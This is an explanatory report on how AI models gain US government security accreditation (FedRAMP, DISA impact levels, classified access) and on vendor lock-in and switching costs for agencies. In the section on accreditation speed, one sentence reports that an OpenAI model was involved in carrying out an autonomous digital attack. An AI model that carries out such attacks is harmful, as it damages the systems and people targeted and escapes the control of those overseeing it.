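# Government accreditation, vendor lock-in and the values of AI models in state systems

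## What must an AI system pass before a government agency may use it?

Security accreditation is how a government decides whether a computer system is safe enough to hold its information. In the United States, a federal agency may not run a system on government data until one of its senior officials has formally accepted the security risk. Most AI models reach agencies as cloud services, meaning they run on servers owned by the developer or a hosting company and staff use them over a network. A chatbot therefore goes through much the same reviews as a payroll tool or a file store. The reviews cost money and take time, and for a while only one developer's models had reached the military's classified work.

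That developer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its software entered classified workflows through a partnership with the contractor Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits that the company placed on military use, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The dispute drew attention to the fact that an agency that installs a model also gets the model's values, which accreditation had rarely had to deal with. "Values" here means only the dispositions that the developer trained into the model, which affect what it refuses, what it favours and how it treats contested questions.

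### From commercial launch to a civilian department

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the head of each agency is responsible for the security of that agency's systems. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, exists so that many agencies can reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. The government's chief information officer started it by memo in 2011. Congress wrote it into law in 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The current policy is Memorandum M-24-15, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in July 2024 (OMB, 2024). A board sets FedRAMP's requirements, while a Director and a programme office handle individual cases.

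A hypothetical American company launches a chatbot for business customers and runs it on servers rented from a large cloud provider. A civilian department wants its staff to use the chatbot to draft correspondence. Later, an Army command wants to use it on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret data.

The department must first categorise its own system, not the chatbot. Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, it asks how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read the data), integrity (someone tampers with it) or availability (the service goes down), and grades each as low, moderate or high. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that a companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of those grades. The grade depends on how the agency uses the chatbot, and the developer does not set it. A chatbot that tidies up public web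 pages might be part of a low system, but if the same chatbot handles benefit claims, the system around it is probably moderate.

The developer must hire and pay an independent assessor from a list that FedRAMP recognises, as FedRAMP has no large inspectorate of its own. The assessor checks the developer's security evidence against the rules and attests to its quality. Older documents call these firms third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* says this arrangement saves taxpayers money by putting the burden of the initial assessment on the provider.

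So the examined party chooses and pays its examiner, much as a listed company does with its auditor. FedRAMP guidance bars an assessor that has advised a company on its security paperwork from then assessing the same service, and FedRAMP's (2026) certification rules hold the company accountable for everything in its package, whoever wrote it. Neither rule removes the assessor's interest in keeping a client. The cost matters more here, though, because a developer may have to pay it before federal sales bring in much. FedRAMP has eased this at the entry level, where an applicant can rely on a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit that many software firms already buy, and need not hire a FedRAMP-recognised assessor before applying.

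Once the company has assembled its evidence, it applies for FedRAMP certification. An agency that has assessed the service can submit its assessment, and that agency's authorizing official then signs the certification. FedRAMP can also assess the service directly, without a sponsoring agency, and its Director then signs. The faster process, called FedRAMP 20x, uses direct assessment. FedRAMP used to call its certifications "authorizations", but changed the term to stop people confusing them with the agency's separate decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

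Each certification now carries a class from A to D, where FedRAMP formerly graded services low, moderate or high. Official pages are inconsistent about how the two scales correspond. A July blog post by FedRAMP (2026) presents Class C as the replacement for moderate, but on a reference page FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements. This is because a class grades how much evidence the provider has promised to supply, and how often, rather than how secure the service is. A very secure product can therefore hold a low class because its maker would not pay for a higher one. FedRAMP acknowledges that many services with excellent security programmes stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

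The department cannot switch on the chatbot until an agency official grants an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to have an ATO even when the cloud service is already certified. The official has to consider what the certification cannot cover, such as the department's own settings, its data, and the other software the chatbot will connect to.

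The official should not repeat the assessment, because the law requires agencies to presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for an ATO at or below the certified level. OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* sets out how an agency may overcome this "presumption of adequacy". The agency must show either a "demonstrable need" for security beyond what the package records, or that the package is wholly or substantially deficient for the purpose. If it does the extra work and issues a new authorization, it must document why the old package was inadequate and inform FedRAMP. Under the 2026 rules, only the head of the agency or an authorized delegate may decide that such a need exists, so a security team can no longer send the vendor another long questionnaire on its own initiative.

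The presumption covers only the assessment. Each department that wants the chatbot still needs its own ATO, though all of them can rely on the same assessment. A second department can accept the assessment's evidence and still decide not to accept the risk. Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Sponsoring Agency Roles Responsibilities* reproduces a FedRAMP explanation that one agency's ATO "is not a government-wide risk acceptance", and OMB adds that a FedRAMP authorization is not an endorsement of the product.

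This is a sensible saving for the government, but it also favours developers that are already certified. Once a developer has paid for its first certification, each new agency costs it comparatively little, while an uncertified rival still faces the full cost. OMB seems to have had this in mind when it restricted the use of FedRAMP status in tenders. An agency may make that status a condition of contract award only if enough vendors hold it for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies.

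### From a civilian department to a secret network

The Army command can reuse part of this work, but the approvals do not carry over. Under OMB's *M-24-15 Section III. Scope of FedRAMP*, FedRAMP covers only systems that handle unclassified information and are not national security systems. The Defense Department grades cloud environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using its own scale of impact levels (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which maintains the department's cloud security rules, defines these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Many federal documents also use "impact levels" to mean low, moderate and high, and DISA warns readers not to mix the two scales.

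Much of the military scale depends on the category of controlled unclassified information, which is material that agencies must or may safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, even though it is not secret. The table compares the two scales. Its middle column gives the 2026 class for the FedRAMP levels and, for the military levels, the FedRAMP baseline from which DISA starts.

| Level | Rough equivalent or starting point | Data covered |
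|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP entry tier | Class A (replaces the "FedRAMP Ready" status) | Public information, pilots and testing |
| FedRAMP low | Class B | Unclassified data whose loss would do limited harm |
| FedRAMP moderate | Class C | Unclassified data whose loss would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP high | Class D | Unclassified data whose loss would do severe or catastrophic harm |
| IL2 | FedRAMP moderate | Public data, and other unclassified data outside the controlled category |
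| IL4 | FedRAMP moderate plus Defense Department controls | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL5 | FedRAMP high plus Defense Department controls | Controlled information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | FedRAMP high plus controls for classified systems | Classified information up to secret |
| IL7 | No entry in DISA's guide | Top secret, in press accounts |

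The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours. IL7 looks like a working name for cloud environments above secret, without a public definition like those of IL2 to IL6. DISA's guide goes only up to secret and refers missions above that to other policies. The newer edition, from December 2025, has the same four levels, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide from Knox Systems, which sells accredited hosting. But the Pentagon used the IL7 label in 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its "IL6 and IL7" networks. DefenseScoop described IL7 as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive material, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only "highly restricted data".

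The chatbot needs two more approvals to reach IL6. First, DISA's authorizing official must grant it a provisional authorization, which declares the service fit to host military data at that level. Then the command, which DISA calls the "mission owner", must obtain an ATO from its own authorizing official, who accepts the risk for that specific use. The provisional authorization covers only that service, so another product from the same developer needs its own.

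A product that runs on an accredited cloud can rely on the security controls already approved for that cloud, an arrangement known as inheritance. For example, a chatbot's developer does not have to show again that the host's data centers have guards and locked doors. The chatbot must still pass its own assessment and obtain its own provisional authorization, because many of the same requirements apply to the application. Because the chatbot relies on the host's controls, it may lose its authorization if the host does.

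IL6 also requires the whole infrastructure to be dedicated and physically separate from the provider's other systems. Users reach it through SIPRNet or another approved circuit. DISA accepts such services only from providers under contract to a federal department or agency, so a company needs a federal customer before it can offer a secret-level version of its chatbot.

Before a company can handle classified material, the government must grant it a facility clearance, which is a determination that the company is eligible for access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes these clearances for defense contractors. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* explains that a company cannot apply on its own and must be sponsored by either the government customer or a prime contractor that already holds a clearance. The contract papers must include a DD 254, the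 form that specifies the classified work. DCSA staff check that the need for access is genuine before the case goes forward, as the agency's *Facility Clearance Roadmap* describes.

A developer may be sponsored for a clearance before it wins classified work, as early as the competition for a contract, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the job site ClearedJobs.Net. But it still needs a sponsor already inside the system that wants its product. That sponsor can be an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' models into government systems, which gives established defense contractors some influence over which developers get in.

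### What the reviews examine

All these approvals draw on one catalogue of controls, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-53. Its current revision dates from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. According to OMB, a FedRAMP assessment aims to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the service, and the detailed rules stay within those aims.

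At Class A, the applicant must address seven items from FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). They cover staff security training, logs of changes to the service, limits on network traffic, account management, strong login methods, incident response, and encryption or similar protection of data. Separate rules require the applicant to find its own vulnerabilities and recommend timetables for fixing them. FedRAMP's 20x pilot used a fuller set of indicators with twelve themes. A summary by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists backup and recovery testing, software inventories and supply-chain risk among them.

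The military adds stricter requirements of the same kind. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires, from Impact Level 4 upward, that an administrator's account lock after three failed logins, that administrators be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", and that data stay under US jurisdiction. At every level, the department must be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that it alone controls.

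None of the Class A indicators or DISA's listed additions concerns a model's values. They cover who can log in to the chatbot, where its data is stored and how fast the company reports a breach, but not what the chatbot refuses to write, whether it leans to one side on abortion or Taiwan, or what it does when an officer asks for help with a target list.

Two terms can mislead on this point. "Integrity" in a security review means that nobody has altered information without permission, so a slanted answer doesn't violate it if the model answers exactly as its developer trained it to. AI developers use "red team" for testers who try to get a model to give harmful answers, whereas OMB's memo uses it for people who imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security.

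None of the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) wrote to decide which chatbots to assess first covers the model's behaviour, though they were the natural place to address it. To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, a guarantee of data separation, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be available through a government purchasing schedule and ready for assessment within two months. The only criterion that concerns the model's training requires that whatever a model learns from a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.

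The rules on later changes have the same gap, which may matter more for AI than the initial review does, since developers replace their models every few months. Under the 2026 scheme, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, a provider must give 30 business days' notice of a "transformative" change, report an "adaptive" one within ten business days of finishing it, and need not report routine ones. All three categories apply to changes likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. If the company retrained the chatbot to refuse far more requests, or far fewer, and ran the new version on the same servers with the same access controls, it would have to log the change. But the wording of the test does not appear to require it to notify anyone of the difference in refusals.

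An agency can still examine a model's behaviour by other means. OMB notes that FedRAMP leaves other legal duties in place, including privacy and records management. A department can also choose to test a chatbot's answers before buying it, or write conditions into the contract. But the certificate contains no evidence of how the model behaves, and the presumption of adequacy gives departments that adopt it later no reason to look for any.

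Accreditation does not distinguish between two equally secure chatbots when one will help to select military targets and the other declines. If it affects whose values enter government, it most likely does so by limiting which developers can seek approval at all. They need money for an assessor, a sponsor with classified work to offer and a host already accredited at IL6. These have no necessary connection with a model's dispositions, but developers do not have equal access to them. If only one or two models are approved, agencies must choose among those models' refusals and leanings, though no reviewer chose them. And if a replacement needs its own approvals, an agency that dislikes those refusals cannot switch quickly. That dependence might let an accredited developer hold the government to the developer's limits, but it might equally give the government a strong motive to end the dependence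 and remove the limits.

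## How do AI models get accredited, and how long does it take?

An AI developer can reach federal users in three main ways. A large cloud company can add the model to a service that already holds government approvals, the developer can take its own product through FedRAMP, or an integrator can install the model on classified systems it already runs. A model can reach a higher security level before a lower one. Claude reached secret-level (IL6) systems through Palantir in November 2024, about six months before AWS had approval to offer it for sensitive unclassified work. A developer seems to need, above all, a host whose systems the government has already approved.

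### Through a large cloud

FedRAMP and DISA accredit cloud services, not the AI models that run inside them as software components, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, a page for prospective buyers. The cloud company therefore does most of the accreditation work.

Microsoft, for example, already ran a separate cloud for the US government with FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals. It offered OpenAI's models there through Azure OpenAI Service, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get an answer back. In September 2024, FedRAMP and DISA added the service to the cloud's existing approvals (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). OpenAI didn't need its own FedRAMP package or a government data center.

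AWS sells models from many developers through a service called Bedrock, and it takes each model through authorization separately. The first batch for its government cloud was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two of Meta's Llama 3 models, approved for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) is dated May 23. Other accounts place the approval in June, including Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's suits against the government. The court wrote that the GSA and the Pentagon had granted "Claude" the authorization, but more exactly, they had approved Bedrock with certain Claude models in it. The batch did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that Anthropic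 had released three months earlier.

Google makes the model and owns the cloud, so it doesn't depend on an outside host. Google Cloud explained when it received FedRAMP High authorization that the approval covers its ordinary commercial cloud, not only an isolated government copy. By November 1, 2024, the company had submitted Gemini for its office software for authorization at the same level, according to Google's *FedRAMP High authorization for Gemini for Workspace* (2024). Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists two separate certifications for Gemini for Government, the company's chatbot for agencies. The chatbot inherits FedRAMP High as part of Google's wider cloud. Assessed on its own under FedRAMP 20x, it has only Class B, the successor to FedRAMP Low, which is two levels below High.

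The big cloud providers also offer their competitors' models. Google sells Claude at FedRAMP High. In June 2026, AWS gained approval to offer OpenAI's GPT models, OpenAI's open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and NVIDIA's Nemotron at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A second host protects a developer if the first one loses its authorization or drops the model. An agency can also sometimes change models without changing clouds.

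Palantir does something similar for whole applications. Its FedStart platform lets other software companies run their products in an environment that Palantir has already had accredited. Google Cloud, which supports the platform, advertises it as a faster path to accreditation. Claude for Government, Anthropic's chatbot for agencies, runs there. The chatbot's FedRAMP High status appears in FedRAMP's public catalogue, the Marketplace, under the name of a Palantir cloud service. Anthropic has no FedRAMP certification for the business version of Claude that it runs itself, or for the interface through which it sells its models directly to programmers.

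How quickly an agency gets a new Claude model depends on the host. Anthropic says the Claude for Government application usually gets new models shortly after their commercial release, but customers of AWS's government cloud have to wait until AWS has authorized each model.

### Through FedRAMP 20x

The older FedRAMP process, now called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST control catalogue, was slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that in October 2024 final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Companies also usually needed a sponsoring agency. Some evidently lost their sponsors partway through, because in August 2026 FedRAMP opened a temporary path called "Lost Sponsor".

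The GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025, mainly changing the evidence a company provides. Under Rev5, a company wrote long descriptions of how it met each control. Under 20x, it shows that it achieves certain outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and where possible uses software to check them automatically and repeatedly. For example, a company might have a written policy that every administrator logs in with a strong method, and an automated check can count the accounts that do not.

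An applicant for Class C, the successor to FedRAMP moderate, would go through roughly these steps under the 2026 rules:

1. It lists the product on the Marketplace as being in "initial implementation".
2. It builds the checks, fixes what they turn up and collects the results.
3. It brings in an independent assessor to examine the evidence.
4. It sends FedRAMP an application and a package showing the state of the service as the company verified it within the previous seven days.
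5. FedRAMP reviews the package and, if satisfied, issues the certification.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP signals acceleration of requirements for machine readable packages* reports that FedRAMP authorized 12 of 26 submissions at the low level in the first pilot round. The process became generally available only in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and applications for Classes B and C opened at the end of August.

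"Direct" certification also depends partly on the big cloud providers. Through its first three phases, 20x accepted only services that ran on infrastructure with a Rev5 certification, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a consultation paper from September 2026. A developer with its own data centers would have to wait for the 2027 rules. So the developer inherits the physical security of another company's cloud either way, but 20x gives it a certificate in its own name for everything above that layer.

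### The priority queue for chatbots

FedRAMP gave chatbots priority in this process. On August 12, 2025, the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to put AI services first, and within a week FedRAMP had published criteria for doing so. To qualify, a chatbot had to have business features, be backed by either five large agencies or the council, and be ready for assessment within two months.

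These criteria favour companies that are already well known. Staff at five large agencies have to want a product before it has the certification that would make it easy for them to use, and they are much more likely to want one they already have on their phones at home. The two-month deadline suits a company that already has a large security team and has sold to banks or hospitals. A developer that only publishes open-weight models for others to run has no hosted chatbot to submit. The council's recommendation could help an obscure product, but FedRAMP recorded that ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the list, had both the recommendation and the demand.

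Prioritized applicants also got help that others did not. FedRAMP (2025) said it would assess the first three services itself, which it had never done before, instead of relying on a firm paid by the applicant. Its staff would also guide agencies through the security packages. GSA admitted in its announcement that the "intense focus" on AI would affect the timelines of other FedRAMP projects.

The three services were ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini for Government and Perplexity's enterprise product. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the scheme was not closed to younger companies. Anthropic's absence is weak evidence that it was excluded, because it already had a FedRAMP High product through Palantir and there is no public sign that it applied and failed.

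Even with priority, the process ran late. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on its priority list on September 2, 2025 and expected it to reach the low level by early November. A government shutdown then took up six weeks, and the certification came on January 9, 2026, a little over four months after acceptance. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing dates Google's certification to January 21, and its *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing dates Perplexity's to February 1.

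OpenAI reached the next level fairly soon. On April 27, 2026, it announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API (OpenAI, 2026), which let agencies use its products at that level without going through Microsoft. Its security and engineering teams had implemented the indicators, gathered and validated evidence, and gone through several review cycles. The Marketplace now lists the certification as a pilot-stage Class C.

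Around the end of October 2026, Perplexity earned the first Class C certification under the final rules, Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The certification allows the GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the product.

### What it costs

There is little public data on how much developers spend on accreditation. In January 2026 FedRAMP opened a consultation titled "Reporting Assessment Costs", which suggests that it did not have good data either.

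Accreditation usually means that a developer has to maintain a second, more limited version of its service for government. The web version of ChatGPT for FedRAMP customers supports only the basic chat mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, and Claude for Government has no web or mobile version. As a result, agency staff get fewer features than a private company's staff would.

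Class A, the new entry tier, lowers the initial cost of accreditation. Once a Class A product has a federal customer, its developer has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. A developer can therefore use Class A to find out whether agencies want its product, but if they do, the developer has to budget for the fuller process soon afterwards.

### Onto classified networks

An integrator and a cloud provider can take over much of the accreditation work, as Claude's move onto secret systems shows. Palantir already had an environment on AWS that DISA had accredited at IL6. It made the Claude 3 and 3.5 models available there through SageMaker, an accredited AWS service for running AI models. Analysts could then use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, which many of them would use to search and combine their organisation's data. Anthropic and Palantir announced the arrangement on November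 7, 2024, and said Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies with IL6 accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), published the next day, also reported that Claude was in Palantir's IL6 system on AWS.

At that point Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for less than five months. The speed was possible because almost everything around the model was already approved. But Anthropic depended on Palantir for the arrangement, and a developer that Palantir did not want to work with would have had to find another contractor in the same small group.

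Anthropic's own clearance took much longer. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court gave no dates for the vetting, so it is unclear whether Anthropic already held the clearance when Palantir first ran Claude at IL6. The court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period, and DCSA still granted the clearance. By March 2025 the Pentagon was also using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through partners' platforms.

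The other two large developers relied on clouds that could reach secret level without an integrator. DISA authorized Azure OpenAI Service at IL6 in early February 2025, and it gained approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud at about the same time. Google's IL6 authorization followed in May 2025 (Palmer, 2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*). It covered a version of Google's cloud that can run without any outside connection, including on a ruggedised box that troops can carry. By then, Gemini was available on Google's systems at both secret and top secret level.

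On paper, three developers' models could run on secret networks by mid-2025. Yet German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, described Claude as "among the only" language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until the dispute of early 2026, and other accounts treat it as the only one in real use there. Both could be roughly right, because an accredited cloud can offer a model that no command has a contract for, or that no command has connected to the software its staff use. Accreditation alone therefore does not explain Claude's position on those networks. Claude also had Palantir's platform to bring it into existing work, but Palantir had other models to choose from, since Phillips named the company as an early adopter of Azure OpenAI Service in Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds.

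### How long it took

The table shows the time from a product's commercial launch to each government milestone, to the nearest month or so. Where a host offers several models, we use the launch date of an early model in the family.

| Developer and product | Commercial launch | Government milestone | Level | Route | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on Azure | March 2023 | September 2024 | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | Cloud | 18 months |
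| OpenAI, GPT-4 on Azure | March 2023 | February 2025 | IL6 | Cloud | 23 months |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 in Palantir's platform | March 2024 | November 2024 | IL6 | Integrator and cloud | 8 months |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AWS | June 2024 | May 2025 | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | Cloud | 11 months |
| Google, Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | December 2023 | By May 2025 | IL6 | Own cloud | Up to 17 months |
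| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | January 2026 | 20x low | Direct | 28 months |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | April 2026 | 20x moderate (pilot Class C) | Direct | 32 months |
| Google, Gemini for Government | August 2025 (agencies only) | January 2026 | 20x Class B | Direct | 5 months |
| Perplexity, enterprise product | April 2024 | February 2026 | 20x Class B | Direct | 21 months |
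| Perplexity, enterprise product | April 2024 | Autumn 2026 | 20x Class C | Direct | 30 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | September 2024 | None by late November 2026 | Seeking moderate | Direct | Over 26 months |

These lags include the time a company waited before seeking accreditation as well as the review itself. ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale for two years when it entered the priority scheme, and certification then took four months. The Azure rows assume that the service included GPT-4 when the approvals came. This is likely, but Microsoft's announcement gives the approval date for the service without listing its models.

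The same problem undermines a popular claim that review is getting faster. *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever*, an unsigned web analysis, bases this claim on a wait for FedRAMP High of 17 months for GPT-4 and three for GPT-4o. Its text looks like a chatbot's answer and refers to "the user's hypothesis". Both waits end on the same day in August 2024, when the analysis says Azure OpenAI Service gained approval. GPT-4o's wait is shorter because OpenAI released it 14 months after GPT-4, when the approval was presumably already in progress. The approval date is also doubtful, as Microsoft puts it in September.

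FedRAMP's own figures are better evidence, but they measure only part of the process. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported taking 30 days or less from submission to authorization. That is much faster than a year or more, but the count starts when a finished package arrives, so it leaves out the months a company spends preparing the evidence and, under Rev5, finding an agency to work with.

The fastest route is probably to update a model inside an accredited product. Agencies could use GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's FedRAMP environment as soon as the Moderate authorization was announced. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the same offering in August 2026, weeks after one of them was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. By late summer, an agency that had accepted the product in spring could be using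 a model that did not exist when FedRAMP assessed the service.

### Who has got through

By late November 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace listed 557 certified services of all kinds, only 37 of which had come through the new 20x process. The total had grown by about 200 since October 2024, so most of the growth came from clearing Rev5 applications faster.

At the start of that month, Will found the following spread of 20x certifications:

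| Class | Under the final 2026 rules | From the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A (entry level) | 7 | None reported |
| B (low) | 0 | 12, including Gemini for Government |
| C (moderate) | 1, Perplexity | About 14, including ChatGPT |
| D (high) | 0 | 0 |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. Anthropic wants a moderate-level certification for Claude Enterprise but has no confirmed date for it. On November 23, FedRAMP still listed the product as in initial implementation, with no class and no agency authorizations.

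The number of certified products is a poor guide to how many agencies use each one. FedRAMP lists one agency authorization for OpenAI and two for Gemini for Government. It says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely but concedes that it lacks the data to show this. In July it also stopped publishing how often agencies reuse an existing authorization, which would have been a natural measure of concentration.

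A longer list of AI products does not necessarily mean a wider choice of model developers. Recent additions to the Marketplace include the coding tools Cursor and Replit and the legal assistant Legora, which rely heavily on models from the large developers. Perplexity's search engine also relies on them in part. An agency could buy four such products and still get most of its answers from one developer's models, with the same refusals and leanings. FedRAMP has just begun to list each product's third-party resources on its Marketplace page, which may make this overlap easier to spot.

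20x has not yet widened the choice of services at the higher levels, since no service has a Class D certification under it. FedRAMP proposed a Class D pilot for at most ten participants, each of which would need a full Class C certification before December 1, 2026. OpenAI's pilot-stage certificate would not count, and at the start of November only Perplexity qualified. Outside the pilot, a service would have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action, so even Perplexity could not apply that way before about May 2027. A Class D service would also have to run on a cloud that is itself certified at Class D. FedRAMP expects that "few commercial services will invest fully" in meeting the standard.

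The details may still change. FedRAMP had planned to publish the final pilot requirements on November 18, but comments on the draft did not close until November 19, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*, a guide by the consultancy Lazarus Alliance. FedRAMP had hoped to offer Class D formally in early 2027.

The choice at FedRAMP High and IL5 has nevertheless grown, because cloud providers have added models. AWS offered models from two developers at those levels in May 2025 and from at least four by June 2026. On classified networks, the Pentagon widened its options through agreements with eight companies, announced in May 2026. In both cases the new models arrived through a host or a contract, and faster FedRAMP review contributed little. A developer without its own certificate at these levels depends in practice on a few companies, such as AWS, Microsoft, Google and Palantir, to carry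 its models. These companies can decline a model for ordinary business reasons, including that its developer's limits on use would make it hard to sell, and no FedRAMP rule requires them to explain.

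## Why is an accredited product hard to replace?

To replace an AI model in a government system, an agency usually has to not only buy a new product but also get it approved, connect it to other software, and check that the work still comes out right. Economists use the term "switching cost" for everything a buyer must spend or give up to change suppliers. Agencies faced high switching costs with office software and cloud services well before they bought chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from those purchases.

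### How switching costs work

The economist Paul Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) that switching costs arise because a buyer wants its own purchases to work together over time. A department with five years of documents in one format wants next year's software to open them. Network effects arise because a buyer wants its purchases to work with what other buyers use. A bureau might choose the same chatbot as the rest of its department so that staff can share what they have learned.

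Switching costs and network effects both give a vendor power over customers after the first sale. Vendors therefore compete hard for that sale, with introductory offers and price wars, according to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the research.

Suppose any vendor can supply a chatbot at a cost of 10 a year, and changing vendors after the first year would cost the agency 6. In the second year the installed vendor can charge almost 16, because switching to a rival that charged 10 would cost the agency 16 in total. Vendors competing for the first year will bid as low as 4, since they expect to recover the loss in the second. The agency pays about 20 over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

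Lock-in does not always leave the buyer worse off. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for the first sale can adequately replace later competition, and can even be fiercer. But they think incompatible products more often weaken competition and add to the incumbent vendor's advantages.

The early bargain also compensates an agency only for the terms it thought to negotiate. The agency can ask for a fixed price in later years, but it can hardly predict what a model will refuse after the developer has retrained it three times. A high switching cost therefore gives the developer some freedom to change both the model's price and its values after the sale.

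### What an agency would have to redo

*Information Rules* (1999), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book on the economics of technology markets, lists the usual sources of lock-in, including contracts, equipment, staff training, stored data and specialised suppliers. Government AI has most of these, plus the cost of new security approvals. How much each matters depends on whether the agency changes only the model or the whole service around it.

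| Cost | Another model on the same accredited host | A new vendor on a new host |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | The agency reviews the change under its existing ATO | The agency issues a new ATO, and the vendor may first need its own certification |
| Integrations | Programmers adjust some connecting code | Programmers rebuild links to logins, records and other software |
| Prompts | Staff re-test all of them | Staff re-test all of them |
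| Training | Little, if the screen looks the same | Staff learn a new product |
| Contract | The host's contract may already cover the model | The agency runs a new purchase and may pay twice for a while |
| Data history | Mostly stays where it is | The agency exports it, or loses it |

Accreditation lock-in is the part of vendor lock-in that comes from approvals. Much of it is delay, which an agency cannot easily shorten by spending more. If no rival product is authorized at the right level, the agency has to wait for one, possibly for more than a year. The wait nearly disappears if the rival is already on the same host as the current product.

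Even if the replacement model is already accredited, an office has to retest the prompts it wrote for the old one. A benefits office might have a few hundred standing instructions for summarising claims or drafting letters, each adjusted until it worked with one particular model. A different model may respond differently to the same instruction or refuse it, so staff have to run the instructions on old cases and compare the results. This takes more work if the office uses the model as an agent to carry out a chain of steps in other software, because an error at one step affects the next.

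An agency's data history includes saved conversations, uploaded files and any version of the model that the agency has tuned on its own material. The agency can usually export the files, but it generally can't take the tuned model to another developer and would have to repeat the tuning.

An agency could lower all these costs by keeping a second supplier in use, but it would pay for that supplier every year, even if it never switched. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports that several larger agencies already buy from more than one cloud vendor and have had new trouble getting the systems to work together.

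### When would a buyer put up with a safety constraint?

Suppose a developer forbids a use that an agency wants, and the agency loses c a month as a result, in whatever unit it measures value. The best rival product has no such constraint but is worse in other respects by q a month. Replacing the installed product would mean a one-time loss of S, and the agency expects to need a model for another T months.

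If the agency stays, it loses c × T. If it switches, it loses q × T, plus S. It does better to stay when c × T is less than q × T + S, or, rearranged:

**(c − q) × T < S**

Suppose c = 2, q = 1 and S = 12, again invented numbers. Over six months, staying costs 12 and switching costs 18, so the agency stays. Over 24 months, staying costs 48 and switching costs 36, so it leaves. The options break even at 12 months, when each costs 24. If the constraint cost less than the drop in quality, the agency would never gain by leaving, however low S was.

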